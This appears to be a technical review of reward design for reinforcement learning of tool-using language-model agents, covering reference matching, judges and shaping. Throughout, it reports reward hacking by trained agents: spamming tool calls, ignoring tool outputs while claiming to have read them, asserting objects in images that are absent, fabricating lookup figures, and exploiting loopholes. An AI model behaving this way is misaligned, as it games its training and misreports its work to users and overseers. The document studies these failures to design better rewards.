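Relaxing the choice of tools requires some evidence about what the calls achieved. In *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the tools read and change databases, so the reward can look at the state of the databases once the calls have finished:

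R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how well the calls match the reference sequence, and R_state measures whether the final databases are equivalent to those the reference produces. P_length penalizes unnecessarily long sequences, and α and γ are weights.

Any set of calls with the right effect passes the database comparison. Suppose the puzzle asks the policy to save its result in a database, and let R_traj be the F1 score for tool names. With α = 0.5 and no length penalty, the correct route 6×3+4+2 earns 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.67, and the wrong route, which reaches 12, earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The correct route scores higher for any α below 0.6; above 0.6, the wrong route does.

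Checking only the final state isn't enough, because many useful calls don't change it. If a user asks for tomorrow's flight times, a rollout that looks them up and a rollout that makes no calls both leave the database unchanged, so R_traj is needed to tell them apart. With α = 0.5, the rollout that makes no calls would still earn half the reward.

Xu and colleagues also allow for differences in argument values. For example, two searches that differ only in the maximum number of results they return could both be fine. When preparing each reference, the system marks the arguments whose values don't affect whether the call is correct. It also generates several candidate solutions to each task but keeps only the best as the reference. Rejected candidates that solved the task another way might have been useful as additional references.

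The training data came from 85 simulated environments with 842 tools. Models first imitated worked examples, then trained on the reward with reinforcement learning. Averaged over four benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 24.1% to 27.3% with imitation and then to 30.8% with reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 29.2% to 30.8% and then to 33.4%. Training on the reward therefore accounts for roughly half of the total gain or slightly more.

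Xu and colleagues varied the weighting of the two main terms, setting α to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Equal weights gave the best BFCL score, 41.38%, beating the database comparison alone and the sequence match alone. This is good evidence for combining them, although it comes from one benchmark. Xu and colleagues kept the weight of the length penalty fixed and did not report a run without marking unimportant arguments, so the contribution of either is unknown.

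*TIER* (2026) drops the reference chain. Its reward depends on whether the calls have the right format, fit the tools' specifications and run, and on whether the final answer is correct, so all valid routes to 24 would earn the maximum. *TIER* reports that rewards based on a reference chain fail on tasks that combine many calls, because they penalize valid alternatives. However, its own approach requires a way to check the answer, a requirement that rewards for tool calls are often meant to avoid.

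### Asking whether the calls gathered enough

For research questions, a language model can judge the tool calls without a reference chain or a stored answer. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, call their version reinforcement learning with tool-use rewards (RLTR). RLTR trains only the policy, or planner, which searches the web and runs code. A second model writes the answer from what the planner found.

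The judge reads the question and the planner's calls, then outputs 1 if no necessary call is missing and 0 otherwise. The completeness score averages several such verdicts. The reward subtracts points for repeated or faulty calls, and a badly formatted rollout gets −1. Any combination of searches can earn full marks if it gathers the needed information. This approach suits questions that depend on gathering information better than it suits the 24 puzzle, where a judge would effectively have to check the answer to notice that the calls never reach 24.

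In one example, a user asks for the difference in temperature between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looks up the weather in Beijing, makes up the figures for Shanghai and gives an answer. A judge that assesses the answer accepts it, but the completeness judge rejects it because the agent never looked up the weather in Shanghai.

Li and colleagues then tested both judges on 925 rollouts that people had labeled as correct or incorrect. The completeness judge matched the human labels 74.59% of the time, and the answer judge 65.30%.

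However, this result doesn't show that the completeness judge is better at catching bad work. Li and colleagues also report F1 scores, here a measure of how well each judge identifies the good rollouts, of 84.64% and 76.17%. Together with the agreement rates, these imply approximately the following counts:

| Judge | Good rollouts accepted | Bad rollouts rejected | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 648 | 42 | 235 |
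| Answer | 513 | 91 | 321 |

The completeness judge did better because it accepted more of the good rollouts. The answer judge rejected about twice as many of the bad ones, the opposite of what the Shanghai example suggests. At least 648 of the 925 rollouts were good, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people at least 70% of the time. If the share of good rollouts was 90%, the highest it could be, accepting everything would have beaten both judges. A reward from such a judge can still be useful in training, but a test with more bad rollouts would measure its reliability better.

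The training results are more encouraging. Li and colleagues compared RLTR with end-to-end training, in which one model both makes the tool calls and writes the answer, and a judge scores the answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, completeness on ordinary questions was 82.7% with RLTR and 69.6% with end-to-end training. On hard questions, the figures were 54.5% and 44.4%.

RLTR trained the planner for completeness, which is also what the evaluation measured. A larger model judged the evaluation, but it came from the same family as the training judge and may share its blind spots. The planner also made more calls as training went on, which could mean better research or just more activity that looks thorough to a judge.

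The more independent measure is how often the final answer matched a stored answer. Li and colleagues took 855 questions from a public Chinese question set, leaving out those that either of two large models could answer without tools. The RLTR system matched the stored answer on 51.6% of them, and the end-to-end model on 45.2%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 45.6% and 40.0%.

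Part of this advantage existed before reinforcement learning. At 8 billion parameters, the system with a separate planner already led after the initial imitation training, with 44.4% against 41.4%. Reinforcement learning then added 7.2 points with the completeness reward and 3.8 with the answer reward. That 3.4-point difference is a fairer estimate of the effect of changing the reward, although dividing the work between two models may also have contributed.

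## How rewards for tool use go wrong

A policy can raise its score for tool use without getting better at its tasks. It may make far more calls than it needs, ignore what the tools return, or match the reference calls more closely without improving its answers. These are all forms of reward hacking, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

### Too many calls

Dariani and colleagues trained models to use chemistry software and tried a reward that depends only on recall, the share of reference calls that the policy reproduces with the same tool and arguments. This reward doesn't penalize other calls, so when the right tool is unclear, the policy can try one after another.

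Within 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to make 18.33 tool calls per question, although the reference solutions average only 3.15. Half of the model's calls repeated a tool it had already used. Its recall for tool names reached 98.25%, the highest of any run, but in 97% of rollouts it used up its budget without giving an answer.

Precision, the share of the policy's calls that match the reference, shows how much of this activity was waste. At 98.25% recall, the model made about 0.9825 × 3.15 = 3.1 matching calls per question, and 3.1 ÷ 18.33 gives a precision of about 17%. (The published figure is 19.70%, slightly higher than these averages imply.)

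The reward also explains the missing answers. It counts only tool calls, so giving an answer adds nothing to the reward and ends the rollout before the model can make another matching call.

The repair is to reward F1, which also takes precision into account. With m matches between the policy's c calls and the reference's n calls,

F1 = 2m ÷ (c + n)

Suppose the reference has three calls:

| Rollout | Recall | Precision | F1 |
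|---|---|---|---|
| 3 calls, 2 of them right | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 18 calls, 3 of them right | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The second rollout earns more than the first under recall but less under F1. While a reference call is still missing, one more call raises expected recall if it has any chance of matching. It raises expected F1 only if that chance is above m ÷ (c + n), which is half the current F1. For the first rollout, this threshold is one in three.

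With F1 as the reward, the same model made 3.06 calls per question, rarely repeated a tool and always gave an answer. Its F1 for tool names was 92.1%, compared with 32.8% under the recall reward.

*ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a different setting. It split each task into sub-questions with known answers, and its reward counted solved sub-questions instead of matching calls. When the reward used recall alone, rollouts grew longer until training collapsed. With precision alone, the policy made very few calls, and training collapsed later. Training with F1 was stable. A single call that solves one of four sub-questions has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.4, while six calls that solve all four have an F1 of 0.8.

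A precision term also needs the tool list to include some tools that the task doesn't require. Tian and colleagues compared three tool lists, and the one with only the tools each task required gave the worst results.

Some newer rewards still don't penalize extra calls. Liu and colleagues designed a reward that pairs each reference call with the best-scoring unused call to the same tool and gives unmatched calls no credit or penalty. A policy could therefore repeat a call with different argument values and get credit for the best version. The rule allows this, but that doesn't show that their policy did it.

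### Too few calls

Models also often learn to stop using tools. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 to zero within seven steps of ordinary GRPO. With a penalty for skipping tools, the model kept calling them, but its responses still often broke the required format. *MENTOR* (2025) reports that small models trained only on outcomes also learned to avoid tools.

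Rewarding tool use only when the final answer is right is meant to prevent pointless calls, but it can discourage useful ones too. *FaithEyes* (2026) tested such a bonus on a model that runs code to examine images. The number of calls dropped toward zero and never recovered, and more of the code failed to run. Under this rule, good tool use earns nothing on questions the model can't yet answer, so training doesn't reinforce working calls on those questions. Scoring the calls separately from the answer avoided both problems.

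### Calls whose results are ignored

A policy can make the right number of tool calls and still not use the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as tool-call hacking, in which the policy earns high rewards by writing valid calls and correct answers, but its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return.

They studied research agents, which search the web, open pages and query databases. Developers usually train these agents with a reward of the form

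R = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer

where λ sets the weight of each part. So the problem arose under a reward that already included the final answer.

The answer term doesn't prevent a policy from searching and ignoring the results. Suppose a policy can already answer 80% of its training questions without searching. On those questions, it gets the same reward whether or not it uses the search results. Using them can increase the reward only on the other 20%, and only when the search finds something useful. The policy gets the format score for any properly written call.

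*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some wider evidence that outcome rewards don't rule out shortcuts. On tool-using tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with answer and format rewards, exploited loopholes in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model. All of the training after the base model differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

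Ma and colleagues look for two signs of tool-call hacking, one of which is that the agent settles on very few tools. After they retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools than it originally had, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page to read it. This is weak evidence by itself, since searching may sometimes be enough.

The other, more direct sign that an agent isn't relying on its evidence is that changing the evidence changes neither its reasoning nor its answer. When Ma and colleagues replaced the text that a tool had returned with the single word "content", DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and went on to look up something else. Ma and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern, but they show only one reasoning step and don't report how often it happens.

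Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, do give rates for a similar test. They studied models that zoom in on part of an image before answering a question about a small object. After the first zoom, they swapped the returned picture for one that either contained the object or didn't, and checked what the model wrote next:

| Model | Claims to see a missing object | Denies a visible object |
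|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI (their model) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes answers yes to almost every question and CodeV almost always answers no, so neither is much more accurate than chance overall. CodeV is more instructive because its training rewarded zooming in on the right place, and it learned where to look without learning to report what was there.

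Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes's training to see how the habit develops. The model claimed to see a missing object 51.7% of the time at the start and every time by the end, while its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. As the model got better at answering from the whole image, it had less need to read the zoomed picture.

A picture may have affected a model's answer even if the model said something false about it. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested two image agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with tool calls forbidden, and also trained a similar model that had never used tools. For 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of these two alternatives also found the solution. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

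These percentages are somewhat too high, because a problem counts if either alternative gets it right, perhaps by luck. But the tool calls also did little to improve accuracy. Among the problems where DeepEyesV2 used a tool, 9.3% went from wrong without tools to right with them, and 9.4% went from right to wrong.

Guo and colleagues then kept DeepEyesV2's calls but blanked out the results. On questions about real-world images, 90.0% of the agent's answers stayed right or stayed wrong. When they kept the results but deleted the calls, the figure was 82.8%, about the same as with no tools. For this agent, writing the call apparently mattered more than receiving the result. Thyme did not show this pattern.

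*ToolGate* (2026) reports similar findings for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most tool calls did not change the answer the model would have given at that point, and helpful calls were about as common as harmful ones. Screening calls before running them reduced their number from 2.73 to 1.02 per task.

### Training on questions that need the tool

Zhao and colleagues address this by filtering the training questions, because no outcome reward will teach the policy to read the tool's result if it can answer without the tool. They measure the current policy's accuracy on each question with the whole image alone and again with the correct close-up added. They then train only on questions where the close-up raises accuracy by at least a set margin.

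Suppose the policy gets a question right 40% of the time from the whole image and 75% of the time with the close-up. The 35-point gain makes the question useful for training. If the policy later reaches 73% without the close-up, the gain is only 2 points and the question drops out of training.

The resulting model, FaithTWI, correctly identified whether the object was present in 94.5% of the swapped pictures. Its accuracy on the visual search benchmark V* was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the untrained model. The training didn't require anyone to grade the model's reasoning. It also included a reward for answering without the tool when possible and some deliberately unanswerable questions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the selection of questions alone. When the model chose its own close-ups, it still reported the object as present in 18.2% of the ones that didn't contain it.

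This approach requires knowing which evidence answers each question. Zhao and colleagues knew this because they wrote questions about objects they had already located. It would be harder to know in open-ended research, where any of several sources might be sufficient.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

Ma and colleagues change the reward but use the same questions. Each passage a tool returns gets an ID number. Before it continues reasoning, the policy must output a judgment of whether the results were helpful (yes or no) and list the numbers of the passages it relies on.

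The citation reward for a step is +1 if the tags are well formed, the cited numbers exist, and a "yes" has at least one citation or a "no" has none. Otherwise it is −1. The rollout's citation reward is the average over its steps.

The evidence-sensitivity reward tests whether the verdict depends on the passages. For one step with a valid citation, the trainer alters the evidence and measures the change in the probability of "yes":

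- If the policy said yes, the trainer replaces the cited passages with off-topic text. The reward is the fall in probability. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.85 earns 0.05.
- If the policy said no, the trainer replaces one passage with text that a language model wrote to look relevant. The reward is the rise in probability.

The answer also gets a score, which early in training mostly reflects whether the cited passages support the answer. As the policy's accuracy improves, the score depends more on whether the answer is correct. The final reward is the average of the citation, sensitivity and answer scores, or −1 if the basic format is wrong.

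A policy could easily game the citation reward alone by answering "yes" at every step and citing the first passage, or by answering "no" and citing nothing. Either strategy earns +1 every time without any reading.

The other scores reduce the advantage of these habits. Suppose the answer score gives 20% of its weight to support and 80% to correctness, and an answer without citations gets no support score. A policy that always says "no" and then answers correctly from memory scores 1 for citation, 0 for sensitivity and 0.8 for the answer, for an average reward of 0.6. A policy that reads its evidence might score 1, 0.7 and 1, for an average of 0.9.

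A subtler strategy would get around this. The replacement passages are off-topic and the lures are on-topic, so a policy can give the right verdicts by checking only a passage's topic. It could then answer from memory and cite a passage that happens to agree. Ma and colleagues define hacking partly by whether the answer responds to changed evidence, but their sensitivity reward measures only the verdict. Generating a new answer from the altered evidence would test this more directly but take more compute. The lures also carry a risk, because the policy earns reward for trusting text that may be false.

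Ma and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did well, at least on accuracy, when tested on seven sets of questions. A language model acting as judge marked 67.4% of its answers correct on average, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. The lead was smaller on word overlap with the stored answers, 57.2 against 52.6, but this measure is more independent of the training because the training reward included a model's judgment of the answers.

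The new model also started by imitating examples written by GPT-5. Imitation alone averaged only 41.9%, so it can't fully explain the lead, but it may have given reinforcement learning a better starting point.

Ma and colleagues then tested the models on biomedical questions with an irrelevant tool added. DeepResearcher's accuracy on one set fell from 38.9% to 31.8%, while the new model's fell only from 45.6% to 43.9%. This suggests that the new model chooses tools more sensibly. But nobody has reported how often its answers change when the evidence changes, so the case that the method improves answers is stronger than the case that it eliminates tool-call hacking.

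### Better tool scores without better answers

Even a policy that makes sensible calls and reads the results may not write better answers. The chemistry study has a less noticed result that illustrates this. Dariani and colleagues first trained three models to imitate reference solutions, then trained them further with the F1 reward for matching calls. They tested each model on 200 questions before and after the second stage:

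| Model | F1 for tool names | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.75% → 95.93% | 139 → 128 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.54% → 95.76% | 131 → 137 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.41% → 95.68% | 131 → 136 |

All three models got better at choosing tools. The two Qwen models also answered more questions correctly, but Llama's pass rate fell from 69.5% to 64.0%, even though it obtained more of the right values from its tools than before.

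If the two tests had used different questions, chance could easily have explained the fall of 11 answers (5.5 percentage points), because the standard error of the difference would have been about 4.7 points. Both tests used the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 11 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If 26 got worse and 15 got better, the fall would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth. Each model was also trained only once.

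Tool scores rose for all three models after reinforcement learning, but their combined number of correct answers stayed at 401 out of 600. This is a safer conclusion than the claim that the reward damages Llama's answers.

Dariani and colleagues also trained Llama with the reward but no imitation, and the results support the same conclusion. The F1 for tool names was 94.47%, close to the 94.75% from imitation alone, but the pass rate was 62.5%, compared with 69.5%. The worked solutions used for imitation end with a complete written answer, while the reward doesn't depend on the answer. When a poor answer follows good calls, GRPO makes both more probable.

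Tool rewards can still improve answers. The reward alone raised an untrained Llama's pass rate from 24.5% to 62.5%. Learning to call the right tools evidently helps a great deal when a model is bad at it, but once more than nine in ten calls are right, most of the remaining errors have other causes.

The obvious fix is to score the final answer as well. Dariani and colleagues tried giving the answer half the weight, but they only used the digit-for-digit comparison that rejected many nearly exact values, and did not try a more tolerant one. CheMatAgent, an earlier system, uses a trained model that scores the final answer to help it search for good sequences of tool calls. With the same Llama model, its pass rate was 72.3% and its F1 for tool names was lower, at 90.8%.

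The share of the reward given for a correct answer also matters. *TIER*, which rewards valid, working tool calls without using a reference chain, gives half of the total reward for a correct answer. With a smaller share, the policy learned to earn the reward for valid calls, and training stalled before the answers improved.

*TIER* also describes a reward that checked whether tool calls ran but not whether they matched the tools' specifications. With this reward, the policy sent most questions to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, whether or not they were relevant. Accuracy on single-call tasks was 87.3%, compared with 94.4% for a reward based only on format and answer.

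### Locked into one route

Rewards based on a reference chain have a further cost on tasks with many valid solutions. Suppose the reference has four calls and the reward is F1:

| What the policy does | F1 |
|---|---|
| Makes all four reference calls | 1 |
| Skips one call that the task didn't need | 0.86 |
| Solves the task with only two of the four | 0.67 |
| Makes all four, finds that one tool is down, and stops | 1 |
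| Does the same, then gets the missing data from another tool | 0.89 |

Every improvement on the reference lowers the score. In the last two rows, a failed attempt earns more than a successful recovery because the reward counts matching calls regardless of what they achieve. A reward that also checks the final state, like Xu and colleagues' reward, reduces the penalty. If matching calls and the final state were weighted equally, the two-call solution would earn 0.83, still less than the reference.

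Recovering from a mistake raises the F1 score when it leads back to the reference solution. In one rollout from the chemistry study, the model wrote an argument name with a space instead of an underscore, received an error message and corrected the call. If the reference has three calls, the corrected rollout has an F1 of 0.86, while leaving the mistake uncorrected would give at most 0.67. The reference solutions contain no failed calls, so the model can't have learned to correct them by imitation.

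In theory, a matching reward encourages a policy to repeat a reference call until it works and discourages it from trying another approach. Experiments so far support only parts of this prediction.

*TIER* includes the most direct test of how rewards can disadvantage alternative routes. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on tasks of up to six dependent calls, with only the reward changed between runs. With ToolRL's reference-based reward, accuracy was 24.4% on four-step tasks and zero on five- and six-step tasks. With *TIER*'s own reward, it was at least 90% at every length.

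*TIER* attributes the failure to the penalty for valid alternatives, but its other results make this doubtful. A reward for format and final answer, which doesn't penalize any valid route, also scored zero on tasks of four or more steps. A version of *TIER*'s own reward without the check that calls run also scored zero on the longest tasks. At two, three and four steps, that version scored 14.7%, 20.0% and 22.2%, close to ToolRL's 14.7%, 17.3% and 24.4%. Since a reward without any reference failed in nearly the same way, the reference may not have been the cause.

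The same models were also run on a public test that includes questions for which no available tool is suitable. On those questions, the ToolRL version correctly declined to call a tool only 0.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the untrained model. Yet the same reward made Qian and colleagues' smallest model much better at declining than an all-or-nothing reward did, so the training data probably matter as much as the reward.

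Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, measured recovery. Their test replaces the result of a model's first call with an error, such as a timeout, and gives credit if the model then makes the correct call. They tested three small models before and after training with ToolRL's reward:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3% → 70.4% | 36.8% → 32.5% |
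| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% → 63.8% | 37.1% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% → 62.8% | 34.4% → 33.2% |

Training improved all three models under normal conditions but clearly did not make them better at recovering from errors. The falls in the last column are small and could be due to chance. When the trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model failed after an error, it made no second call 47% of the time and a wrong one 53% of the time.

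A model of the same size trained to imitate reference calls did far worse, recovering only about 2% of the time, although its normal accuracy was 59.8%.

More varied training data can reduce this weakness without any change to the reward. Zhou and colleagues retrained the 3-billion-parameter model with the same matching reward on examples altered to include typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. Its accuracy after an error rose from 32.3% to 41.2%, although no training example included a failed call.

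The test gives credit only for the correct original call, so it doesn't measure whether a model would switch to a different tool. *Bench2Robust* (2026) studies this by blocking some tools and providing others that can reach the same data. Its untrained models usually recovered too rarely to give reinforcement learning many successes to learn from, so the method gives them records of which switches had worked before. A model may therefore fail to find another solution even when it would be rewarded for one.

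The way matching rewards work gives fairly strong reason to infer that they suppress shorter or different routes. Nobody appears to have tested this by training the same policy with and without a penalty for valid alternatives, keeping everything else equal, and counting the routes each version used.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that agents often fail on long tasks because they stray from the usual tools, which it defines as those that appear in more than half of the successful attempts. This definition counts against uncommon solutions, even correct ones. If 60% of successful attempts at a puzzle use multiplication and subtraction, and the other 40% use multiplication and addition, the usual tools are multiplication and subtraction. A correct solution from the second group shares one tool with the usual set, out of three across both, so its adherence score is 0.33. Still, if most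 departures from the usual tools are mistakes, a reward that discourages them could make an agent more reliable on average, though it would also discourage the few that are improvements.

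## Combining process and outcome rewards

Outcome rewards don't identify which steps in a rollout were good, and a policy can earn step scores without solving the task, so designers often use both kinds of reward. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the difficulty as adding step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of the outcome check. The obvious way to combine the two rewards is to add them, but whether that works depends on more than their weights.

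### When a weighted sum prefers a failure

Let P be a rollout's process score, between 0 and 1, and let O be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With weight w on the process score,

reward = w × P + (1 − w) × O

A failed rollout earns w × P_fail, and a successful one earns w × P_success + (1 − w). The failure therefore earns more whenever

w > 1 ÷ (1 + g), where g = P_fail − P_success

The gap g can't exceed 1, so any process weight below one half keeps every success above every failure. Above one half, a failure with a high enough process score can earn more reward than a success. The earlier limit of 0.6 for combining tool-name and database scores in the 24 puzzle is this condition with a gap of 2/3.

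This safe limit disappears if the process score has no maximum. If a success is worth 1 and each valid tool call is worth 0.1, a failure with eleven calls beats a success with none. The scale of the process score matters too. *AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains models to use visual tools, scores each call from 0 to 4 and adds the average to an accuracy score. If accuracy is worth at most 1, its weight has to be more than four times the weight on tools to guarantee that every success scores higher than every failure.

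Training can still reinforce failures even when every success earns a higher reward than every failure. Suppose w = 0.4 and a group has four rollouts: a success with a process score of 0.5, a failure with a score of 1, and two failures with scores of 0. Their rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.3. The failure with a process score of 1 is above the mean, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +0.30 and makes it more probable. This helps if the failure was a near miss, but it does harm if the failure was the faultless route to 12.

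GRPO can also cancel the weight. Suppose all four rollouts are correct, their process scores are 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.92, and w is 0.1. The rewards differ by 0.002, but dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of −1 and +1. Any nonzero weight would give the same result, because only the process score varies. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) normalizes the two rewards separately, so that noise in the process score can't disturb the correctness signal. If w then applies to the normalized process score, the advantages in this group shrink to ±0.1.

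### What different mixtures did in practice

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied the weight directly. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and changed only the reward. Their process score is the share of steps whose calculation matches one in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

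| Weight on process | Weight on outcome | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The mixtures that could rank a failed rollout above a successful one did best, and the mixture with a weight of 0.1, which never could, did worst. This is probably because failed rollouts with high process scores are rare on these problems. The last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer, so a rollout that matches every step has almost certainly solved the problem. The process score then works like the outcome reward with partial credit, which should help a small model that often fails.

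The experiment is too small to settle the choice of weights. Palandye and colleagues trained each version once, and they call the differences indicative rather than statistically confirmed. The dip at 0.1 could come from a real conflict between the two signals, as they suggest, or from an unlucky run. School problems also have short solutions. A reward for matching reference steps would be harder to justify on tasks where valid methods differ more.

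The reasoning did not improve along with the answers. On 45 test questions, the process-only model's reasoning was valid 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model, 56% for the untrained model and 60% for the 0.9 mixture. These results contradict the abstract, according to which process-only training produced more valid reasoning. The process-only model also deviated most from the reference length. A small outcome term may therefore have helped keep the reasoning valid and closer to the reference length, although 45 questions is a small sample.

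*ProcessThinker* (2026) provides some support at a larger scale. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about videos and also found the largest gains when it emphasized process rewards. It scores steps by sampling continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does, so the policy doesn't have to imitate a reference solution.

Step rewards failed badly in a study of customer service agents. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle airline requests, such as cancellations, from a simulated customer. A task succeeds if the final database is correct. They added a reward for each turn: 1 for a call that exactly matches the reference, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for looking something up, 0.1 for any other change to the database, and small penalties for errors and duplicates.

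Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on these values lowered its test pass rate from 58% to 54%, even though the values look sensible. A version trained on outcomes alone passed 68%.

Modecrua and colleagues then measured which kinds of turn correlated with success in 5,952 rollouts. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed rollouts (50.1% and 50.0%), so rewarding them did not help the policy learn to succeed. They cut the reward for lookups to zero and replaced the 0.1 reward for other database changes with a penalty. They also changed how the advantage combines turn rewards with the outcome. The repaired version reached 69.5%.

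By the paper's own estimates, the step rewards account for about four points of the 14-point gap. The paper attributes 70% of the gap to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the outcome-only run, and 25% to updates spent on uninformative turns. It attributes only 5% to the mismatch given as the cause in the abstract, in which a turn's own reward and the outcome push in opposite directions. In a failed rollout, for example, a lookup's advantage of about +0.05 is outweighed by an outcome advantage of about −0.87.

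A second comparison, with a 4-billion-parameter model, used more similar learning rates. The model scored 57.3% with step rewards and 64.6% with outcome rewards, so step rewards probably do hurt performance. It is less certain that the repaired rewards are better than plain outcome rewards, since the gain for the larger model was 1.5 points, or three of the 200 test conversations.

### Potential-based shaping

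One kind of step reward can't change which policy is best, however badly someone designs it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

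where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole rollout, each state's potential appears twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. Everything in between cancels, and the discounted total after T steps is

γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that for tasks that end after a limited number of steps, the potential of every final state must be zero. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(first state), which is the same for every rollout on a task, so they can't change the order of the rollouts.

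Here are two routes in the 24 puzzle with γ = 1. The potential is a model's estimated chance of success from each position, and it returns to zero when the rollout ends:

| Step | Potential | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6×3 = 18 | 0.5 → 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 18+4 = 22 | 0.75 → 0.9 | +0.15 |
| 22+2 = 24 | 0.9 → 0 | −0.9 |
| **Total** | | **−0.5** |
| 6+4 = 10 | 0.5 → 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10+3 = 13 | 0.25 → 0 | −0.25 |
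| 13+2 = 15 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **−0.5** |

With an outcome reward of 1 for success, the first route receives a total reward of 0.5 and the second receives −0.5, so their totals still differ by 1.

The extra rewards do help with credit assignment if each step gets credit only for the rewards from that step onward. Those rewards add up to the outcome minus the potential just before the step. In the failed route, the totals are −0.5 for 6+4, −0.25 for 10+3 and 0 for 13+2.

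A wrong potential still leaves the best policy unchanged, which is valuable on tasks with many valid solutions. For example, a grader might undervalue solutions that use fractions. If its score is added as a plain bonus, a correct solution with fractions could permanently receive less reward than a correct one in whole numbers. If the score is used as a potential instead, it might slow learning, but both solutions would end with equal totals. The best policy stays the same even if the potential changes during training. Shaping does not correct errors in the outcome reward, such as a checker that rejects solutions with fractions.

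Most bonuses for tool use don't have this form. A reward of 0.1 for each valid call gives a rollout with ten valid calls 0.9 more reward than a rollout with one. This would count as shaping, with a potential of 0.1 times the number of valid calls so far, only if the final step subtracted the whole bonus. Designers usually don't want that, because they want good calls to raise the total reward.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that under potential-based shaping with γ = 1, returning to an earlier state adds a net potential of zero, so a policy can't gain reward by going in circles. A bonus for every call, by contrast, is earned again on each loop. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that repeated bonuses can favor longer rollouts, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which rollout is preferable. Ng and colleagues also proved that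 no other kind of bonus based on moves between states is safe for every task, so a designer who uses one needs another reason to trust it.

Shaping also does little when GRPO gives each rollout a single score. If the final potential is zero, shaping adds the same total to every rollout on a task, and subtracting the group mean removes it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies shaping to whole responses but sets only the starting potential to zero, so the shaping terms add up to the reasoning score of the finished response. Because that score varies between rollouts, it can guide training, but the shaping terms no longer cancel.

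### Paying for good steps only after a success

A simpler safeguard is to multiply the process score by the outcome, so that a failure earns nothing for its steps. *StructReward* (2026), a method for questions about images, uses

reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × agreement)

The "steps" term measures overlap with reference steps, and "agreement" measures whether the last step matches the submitted answer. If every term runs from 0 to 1, a well-formatted wrong answer gets a reward of 0.10 regardless of its steps. A correct answer gets 0.35 if none of its steps match and about 1.21 if everything matches.

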